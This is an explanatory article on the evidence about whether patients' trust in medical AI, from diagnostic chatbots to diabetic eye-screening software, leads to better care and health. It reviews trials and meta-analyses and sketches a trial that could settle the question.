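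An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the simulation works. The AI or the physician starts with a little information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to make a diagnosis. A program called the Gatekeeper supplies the findings and makes up plausible results for tests that the original case didn't include. Another program judges the final diagnosis. MAI-DxO chooses its questions and tests by simulating a panel of clinicians with different roles.

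Taken at face value, the emergency figures mean that if 100 patients chose a physician's diagnosis over the AI's, 33 fewer would be diagnosed correctly. If they accepted the AI's diagnosis half the time, at random, about 64 would be diagnosed correctly, compared with 80 if they always accepted it. On the hard cases, rejecting the AI's diagnosis would mean 47 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients. Always distrusting a system like this therefore looks much more dangerous than always trusting it.

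The real harm is probably smaller. The physicians worked individually, and the comparison left out specialist teams, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. A doctor would normally consult a colleague about a case as unusual as those in the *New England Journal*. The emergency cases are more relevant to most patients, but even there the AI got its findings from a program that gives clear, complete answers. Bean and colleagues found that real patients give less orderly accounts. The simulation also did not measure patient outcomes, and a wrong diagnosis does little harm if the treatment would have been the same or a second visit corrects the error. Microsoft plans a study with real patients in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians.

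Even so, the gap is too large to come entirely from the test conditions. If the AI's true advantage on emergency cases were only a third of what was measured, rejecting it would still mean 11 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 cases.

Patients who ignore AI can also miss out on help in deciding whether they need a doctor. Cotte and colleagues studied patients' intentions and subsequent care after they used an AI tool to assess their symptoms. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* that the tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. ChatGPT Health's results suggest the opposite, so the benefit seems to depend on the tool. People who distrust all such tools equally give up the good ones too, for reasons that may have little to do with performance.

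### What helps patients tell the difference

A chatbot could show patients how confident it is in each answer, but this helps only if its confidence is lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 of Ruth's questions and gets 90 right. If it reports 90% confidence every time, that figure is accurate but doesn't help her identify the 10 wrong answers. Now suppose it marks 80 answers as confident, of which 79 are right, and 20 as doubtful, of which 11 are right. Ruth could follow the 80 and phone a nurse about the rest. If the nurse is right about 18 of those 20, Ruth ends up with 97 correct answers instead of 90, after 20 phone calls. A standard line telling her to consult a doctor after every answer also doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

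The skin experiment suggests that showing a confidence score alone doesn't do enough to protect people from the AI's mistakes. Participants who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong. Xu, who led the research, told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes tell people plainly not to rely heavily on its answer. The idea is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

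Sources help a patient check that a claim isn't invented, but they are worse at showing what an answer leaves out. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 medical questions already examined by Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of the research on a treatment or test. On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies the reviews included, and the share varied widely between answers. An answer can be right without citing every study, but a patient who confirms that every citation is real still can't know whether the uncited studies had different findings.

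A clinician can check things that a patient can't. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians in a Boston study watched 98 patients' conversations with Google's AMIE chatbot and corrected or added to as many as six of them (at most about 6%). Without the physicians, those patients might have gone home with wrong or missing information. But a physician had to watch each conversation in full, which nobody can do for every question that people type into a chatbot at night. A doctor who hears about the answer a week later can't undo what the patient has already done.

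How well a clinician's check works also depends on the clinician. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin condition in a photograph, and wrong AI advice with a convincing explanation did not mislead them the way it misled the public. Medical students were more easily misled than experienced doctors. But in the earlier experiment, wrong suggestions swayed even very experienced radiologists, so a doctor's check is better than a patient's own but won't always catch the error.

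Both doctors and members of the public did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before making up their own minds. Before asking the chatbot, a patient like Ruth could write down what she thinks is wrong and what would make her go to hospital. If the chatbot then tells her to wait, she will at least notice that it has changed her plan, and can ask why. The drawback when the AI is usually right is that people who have already made up their minds may be slower to accept good advice. The habit makes most sense where a mistake would be serious.

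An AI's track record on the same task is, in principle, the most useful guide to how much to trust it. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) argues that AI is strong at diagnosis but that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. That division may be too broad or already out of date. In *First, do NOHARM*, many AI systems working alone wrote better treatment plans than generalist doctors, though the doctors had ideas that the AI missed. MAI-DxO's 80% on emergency diagnoses doesn't show whether ChatGPT Health can judge who needs an ambulance, because that is a different task for a different product.

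For Ruth, a useful record would give separate accuracy figures for explaining a test result and for deciding whether she can wait a month, based on patients who typed their own questions into the version she is using. It would also show how often the chatbot wrongly reassured patients, since that is the mistake she is least able to catch. If the chatbot's accuracy were 97% for explanations and 60% for decisions about waiting, she could trust its explanation of retinopathy but ring the clinic to ask whether she can wait a month.

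## Does trust lead to better care and better health?

Suppose the retinal software finds early disease in Ruth's left eye. For her trust to help save any of her sight, she has to come to the clinic, tell the doctor the truth about her diabetes, let the software read her photographs, and believe the result enough to make the three-hour journey to the specialist. The treatment also has to work. Trust could plausibly help with each of these steps except whether the treatment works, but a failure at any one of them can prevent her from benefiting.

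Each step needs its own evidence. To show that trust brings people to the clinic, researchers have to record both the visits patients make and the ones distrustful patients skip. To show that it makes patients candid, they have to check what patients tell the doctor against another source, such as pharmacy records. Counts of refusals show whether patients accept the AI, and attendance records show whether those with a positive result follow it up. To show that health improves, researchers have to measure something such as eyesight or blood pressure after treatment has had time to work. A survey showing that trusting patients are happier with their care isn't evidence for any of these steps.

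### Trust in doctors and patients' health

Researchers have studied these questions for much longer with doctors than with AI. Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues (2017), in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, pooled 47 studies with 34,817 participants, most of them in North America. Each study used an established trust questionnaire and at least one health outcome. The overall correlation was 0.24, but it differed greatly between outcomes:

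| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with trust | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with care | 15 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Health behaviour, as patients reported it | 21 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Symptoms, as patients reported them | 13 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Health as rated by an observer | 2 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.36 |
| Objective measures, such as blood pressure | 15 | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.03 |

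Trust accounts for about a third of the variation in satisfaction, about 2% of the variation in health behaviour and practically none in objective measures. The satisfaction figure is the least informative because trust and satisfaction overlap, and patients who say they trust their doctor are unlikely to say they are dissatisfied with their care. The behaviour figure depends on patients' own reports of whether they take their tablets or go for screening, and patients who like their doctor may not want to admit to skipping either.

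The pooled studies rule out a large effect of trust on objective health but not a small one, even though the correlation was −0.02. Birkhäuer and colleagues suggest that trust may work indirectly, by making patients more likely to take their medicine. Such an effect would be very hard to detect. If trust has a correlation of 0.14 with taking medicine, and taking medicine has a correlation of 0.2 with blood sugar, the correlation between trust and blood sugar by this route would be only 0.14 × 0.2, or about 0.03, which is at the upper edge of the interval in the table.

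The true correlations may be lower than the published ones. Better studies tended to find weaker correlations, and the pattern of results suggests that some small studies with disappointing findings were never published.

### Good care also produces trust

Most of the 47 studies measured trust and health at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. For example, 100 patients might start a new drug with the same trust in their doctor. If the drug works for 60, who then trust the doctor more, and fails for 40, who then trust the doctor less, a survey a month later would find that trusting patients are healthier, even though trust had no effect on anyone's health. Trust and health could also be linked because a good doctor improves patients' health by prescribing well and earns their trust by listening.

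Patients who trust their doctors more report fewer symptoms but don't have lower blood pressure. One possible explanation is that patients trust doctors who make them feel better, and they can't feel their blood pressure. Another is that cheerful people give higher ratings to both their doctors and their health.

Studies that measure trust before health give slightly better evidence on whether trust improves health. In the four studies that did so, the average correlation was 0.23, close to the overall figure. The interval runs from −0.02 to 0.45, so four studies are too few to rule out no relation, though Birkhäuer and colleagues call the association the same. They also cite individual studies with conflicting results. A long-term study of people with diabetes linked trust to better blood sugar control, while a study of people with hypertension found no link with blood pressure. Even a study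 that measures trust first can mislead if earlier good care produced both the trust and the later health.

Experiments are more convincing. Birkhäuer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 13 randomised trials in which the patient-clinician relationship had some effect on health. Such trials can show that a better relationship improves health, but a better relationship usually includes clearer explanations and more attention as well as more trust. *Meeting the challenges of the 21st century*, which draws on Taylor and colleagues' review of half a century of research, describes a field in which most studies are one-off surveys or interviews and only a handful tested an intervention.

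### Eye screening with an answer on the spot

For AI, the most relevant evidence comes from three randomised trials of eye screening for people with diabetes, which measured how many patients went on to see a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports on ACCESS, an American trial with 164 patients aged 8 to 21. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviews six studies, including a Rwandan trial called RAIDERS. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and a Tanzanian medical centre ran the largest trial, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. LSHTM reports the results in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026).

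| Trial | AI group | Comparison group | Saw a specialist (AI v comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI exam at the diabetes clinic, result at once | Referral to an eye doctor, with scripted education | 64% v 22% in six months |
| Rwanda | AI result at once, in a colour-coded report | Result after three to five days, by text and phone | 51.5% v 39.6% in a year |
| Tanzania | AI result at once, with counselling in person | Result and counselling by phone, usually after two to four weeks | 35.9% v 18.2% in eight weeks |

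The American percentages cover different kinds of patients. The 64% who saw a specialist were 16 of the 25 patients with a positive AI result. The 22% were 18 of the 82 patients whom the clinic referred without any result, and none of those 18 turned out to have the disease. About the same number of people saw a specialist in each group, not counting any in the AI group who went despite a negative result, so the AI mainly changed who went. Young people who have just been told that something may be wrong with their eyes have a better reason to go than those told only that they are due for a check.

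The larger gain was in the eye exam itself, which all 81 patients in the AI group had, compared with 22% of the others. Trust probably had little to do with this, since the AI group had the exam at the clinic while the others had to arrange a separate visit. Earlier research had found that young people missed eye exams because of transport, lack of time and confusion about whether they needed one. Only six of the 170 eligible patients declined to join the trial, so even if all six objected to the AI, distrust kept very few people away.

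Many of the positive results were also wrong. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the images, the software had a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) of 100% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) of 78.9%. These rates imply that, of the 25 patients among 81 who tested positive, about 10 had the disease and 15 did not. The 64% could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of patients with the disease who reached a specialist.

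The Rwandan trial comes closer to isolating a cause. The AI graded everyone's photographs and flagged 275 patients who needed a specialist. The researchers randomly assigned these patients either to hear this immediately or to wait until a person had graded the images too. If patients strongly preferred a human's verdict to a machine's, more of those who waited should have gone to the specialist. Fewer did, though the delay could have hidden some distrust of the AI. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patients who heard immediately also went sooner.

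But the groups differed in more than timing, because one received a report at the clinic and the other a text and a phone call. The difference in visits was also barely statistically significant. About 70 of 136 patients went in the AI group and 55 of 139 in the other, and with one fewer visit in the AI group, the difference would have missed the usual threshold.

In Tanzania, patients who went to a specialist did so an average of 10.9 days after screening in the AI group and 36.9 days after screening in the comparison group. That 26-day gap is close to the comparison group's usual wait of two to four weeks for a result, according to the trial's protocol, Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2024). The two groups may therefore have acted about equally fast once they had their results. If the eight-week limit ran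 from the day of screening, the comparison group also had only four to six weeks to see a specialist after the results arrived. Some patients in that group may have gone in the ninth or tenth week, which would make the true difference in attendance smaller than 35.9% against 18.2%.

LSHTM's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* suggests that talking to a health worker in person partly explains the difference. Trust could be one reason, since a patient who can ask a nurse questions may leave with more confidence in the result or in the nurse. She may also leave with a better understanding of the disease, or just with directions to the clinic. The trial did not vary these separately, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

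Across all six studies that Leigh and colleagues pooled, patients in the AI programmes were 1.89 times as likely to attend, but the results varied enormously and four studies were not randomised. Most programmes also included other support, such as text reminders, a phone call to book the appointment or advice about diabetes. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low and point out that clinics could give immediate results without AI if someone qualified were there to read the images.

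In the American trial, 96% of the AI group were satisfied with the exam and 85% said they would probably choose it again. Patients liked the quick exam, but none of the three trials shows that trust led anyone to see the specialist, because none set out to change how much patients trusted the AI.

### Who gained at Johns Hopkins

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) examined the same kind of screening in ordinary care. Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American health system, began using autonomous AI at some of its primary care clinics in 2020. The researchers compared more than 17,000 adults with diabetes in 2019 to a similar number in 2021. The share who had their yearly eye test rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at clinics that adopted the AI and stayed at about 40% at the others. After the researchers adjusted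 for differences between the patients, the rise was 7.6 percentage points greater at the AI clinics.

Black patients gained more than average. Their testing rate rose by 12.2 points at the AI clinics and fell by 0.6 points elsewhere. The rate among patients insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, rose by 13.7 points at the AI clinics.

In the survey by Carmona Clavijo and colleagues, Black respondents were less comfortable than White respondents with a doctor's AI tool. At Johns Hopkins, however, the testing rate rose more among Black patients than among White patients, for whom it rose by 5.8 points. Convenience fits this pattern better than trust in AI does. In an earlier focus group, African American patients had named transport, lack of free time and inconvenience as the main obstacles to eye exams, and a camera at the primary care clinic removes much of all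 three. But the survey and the clinics involved different people, so the comparison can't rule out that some Black patients avoided the test because they distrusted it.

Huang, Channa and colleagues suggest that distrust may explain why some groups gained almost nothing, including Asian patients (0.4 points), patients with military insurance (2.8) and those who did not speak English (2.8), but they did not test this. The explanation looks doubtful for Asian patients, because Nong and Platt found Asian Americans more likely than White Americans to trust their health system with AI, although their sample was small. Asian patients and those with military insurance already had testing rates above 60%, which left less room to improve. The AI clinics had only about 200 Asian patients and even fewer who did not speak English, so the real change in either group could have been several points up or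 down.

The study was not randomised, and it measured attendance in 2021, an unusual year because clinics were still recovering from the pandemic. It also counted tests but did not track what happened after a positive result.

### Where patients drop out

For screening, the chain reduces to a multiplication. The share of people with disease who reach a specialist is:

uptake × sensitivity × follow-up

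The American trial's figures were 100%, 100% and 64%, so 64 of every 100 people with disease would reach a specialist. If distrust cut uptake from 100% to 80%, about 51 would.

| Change | Uptake | Sensitivity | Follow-up | Reach a specialist, per 100 with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 64% | 64 |
| Distrust lowers uptake | 80% | 100% | 64% | 51 |
| Distrust lowers uptake and follow-up | 80% | 100% | 50% | 40 |
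| Software misses more disease | 100% | 87% | 64% | 56 |
| Better follow-up | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80 |

The 87% is the software's sensitivity in an earlier trial with adults. The loss from distrust also depends on who refuses, because the multiplication is correct only if people who refuse the AI would have been as likely as anyone else to see the specialist. If the 20 who refuse would never have gone, 64 people still reach one, but if all 20 would have gone, only 44 do.

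Few patients seem to refuse AI at the start. Clinics that counted refusals mostly found rates of about 2% or lower, so persuading all of these patients would add only one or two people per 100. Many more patients drop out after a positive result. More than a third did so in the American trial, and in Tanzania almost two-thirds of the AI group had not seen a specialist after eight weeks. If more trust is to improve eye care, it would mainly be by getting more patients to follow up after a positive result.

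Whether more trust would lead more patients to attend follow-up depends on why they miss it. Ansari and colleagues describe an American programme in which patients who missed follow-up had not known they needed it, had language or scheduling problems, or feared the diagnosis. An interpreter and a booked appointment would help with most of these problems. Fear is more closely related to trust, but a patient can be afraid because she believes the result.

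Reaching a specialist doesn't guarantee better health either. The published results of these trials cover tests and visits, but none shows how many patients kept sight they would otherwise have lost.

### Better care that patients don't choose

AI can also improve care without the patient deciding anything. In the Aberdeen breast screening study, the software could prompt a second look at a woman's scans as long as she attended. Michigan Public (2026) describes a similar case in Nairobi, Kenya, where an AI tool checks the work of clinical officers, health workers who treat patients without a doctor present. One of them, Njeri, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. The infant's family had to trust Njeri enough to take the child to the specialist, but they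 did not need to trust the software or even know about it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this tool with 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Half the officers had the AI's help. Independent experts judged their notes to be better, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times those of the other officers.

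Patients' health hardly differed between the two groups. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but that difference could also be due to chance. Many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does. Detecting a modest effect on serious outcomes such as death might take more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

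This result is discouraging for the idea that trust improves health, at least in the short term. The Kenyan tool acted directly on treatment decisions, yet the researchers could not measure a benefit two weeks later. Trust acts less directly, by changing whether patients come, what they say and whether they follow advice, so its effect should be even harder to detect. Trust might matter more in chronic illnesses such as diabetes, where patients make the same decisions every day for years.

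Clinicians' distrust, rather than patients', may have limited the Kenyan tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They rated about 92% of its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. These figures don't prove distrust, because clinicians may have been short of time or medicines, but greater trust among patients would not have changed how often clinicians followed the advice.

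Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, told the university that AI can work in clinics without undermining patients' trust. The trial supports this only weakly. It measured satisfaction, which was the same in both groups, but patients could not see the AI on the officer's screen and might have felt differently if they had later found out it was there.

### Visits avoided and facts withheld

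Losing trust could therefore matter more than gaining it. A patient who comes to distrust her clinic because of its AI may stay away altogether and lose access to her doctor as well as the software. *Meeting the challenges of the 21st century* reports that a lack of trust leads people to delay seeking care and getting vaccinated. That conclusion concerns trust in healthcare generally, so it does not show that AI keeps anyone away. The research behind it also has the usual problem that people who distrust clinics may differ in other ways that could explain the delays, such as having worse clinics.

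If AI did keep people away from care, the missed visits could cancel out the benefit of good software. The Aberdeen software helped to find 11 more cancers among the 10,889 women in its evaluation. If ordinary screening finds cancer in eight of every 1,000 women, about 1,400 women would have to skip screening because of the AI for their undetected cancers to offset those 11, and nothing suggests that so many did.

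Patients can also come to the clinic but say less. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed patients in New York, and many expected to censor themselves in front of an AI scribe. If they do, the harm could be serious and hard to trace. Suppose Ruth has stopped taking her evening diabetes tablets but doesn't want a machine to record it. Her doctor sees high blood sugar, assumes the dose is too low and raises it. If Ruth then starts taking all her tablets again, her blood sugar could fall dangerously low, and her record would show only that the doctor had responded sensibly to a test result.

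That is a guess based on what patients say they would do. Some may talk as freely as before once the conversation begins. Others may be more open with a machine than with a doctor, as LaRosa and Danks expected. Researchers could test this by randomly switching the scribe on or off for patients who had agreed to either, then comparing what patients say about their tablets with pharmacy records. If patients who haven't collected their prescriptions admit it less often when the scribe is on, the scribe is depriving doctors of information they need.

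### A trial that could settle it

To learn whether trust in AI improves care, researchers would have to change how much patients trust it and keep everything else the same. Eye screening would suit such a study well, because the test is quick, the next step is clear and clinics record who attends.

All patients in such a trial would be tested with the same software, get their results immediately and receive the same offer of an appointment. Before the test, a nurse would spend three minutes with each of them. Half, chosen at random, would hear who had tested the software, how often it is wrong for people like them and which doctor is responsible for its mistakes. The other half would hear how the camera works, so that both groups got equal attention. The nurse would explain the danger of untreated eye disease to everyone in the same words. The researchers would then ask all the patients how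 much they trusted the software, count refusals and check clinic records for visits to the specialist.

If trust and attendance both rose, trust would be the likely reason for the rise in attendance. If trust rose but attendance did not, something else would be keeping patients away, and clinics would do better to spend their money on transport and reminders. If attendance rose but trust did not, the nurse's explanation would have worked in some other way, perhaps by making the result easier to understand.

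Leigh and colleagues want trials that separate the effects of the AI, the speed of the result and the extra help that often comes with it. The same trials could include trust as a factor. For example, half of each group could receive the result immediately and half after two weeks, which would show whether trust matters more when patients have time to reconsider.

Attendance alone would be a poor measure of success, because patients who trust the software more also trust its mistakes more. In the American trial, about 15 of the 25 positive results seem to have been false alarms, and sending more patients with false alarms to a specialist wastes their time and the specialist's. A patient who trusts a negative result too much might ignore blurred vision six months later. The researchers would therefore need to have specialists grade every photograph, then count necessary and unnecessary visits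 separately.

A trial like this is feasible. Suppose half of the patients who test positive would normally see a specialist. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, researchers would need about 770 patients who test positive. If a third of patients test positive, as in Rwanda, researchers would have to screen about 2,300 people, roughly as many as took part in Tanzania.

A trial that measured eyesight would need far more patients. If 10 in 100 patients with a positive result would lose some vision over the next few years, and the extra visits prevented one of those 10 losses, the trial would need about 27,000 patients with a positive result and would have to screen about 80,000 to find them. It would also have to follow them for years, and by then the clinics would probably be using different software.
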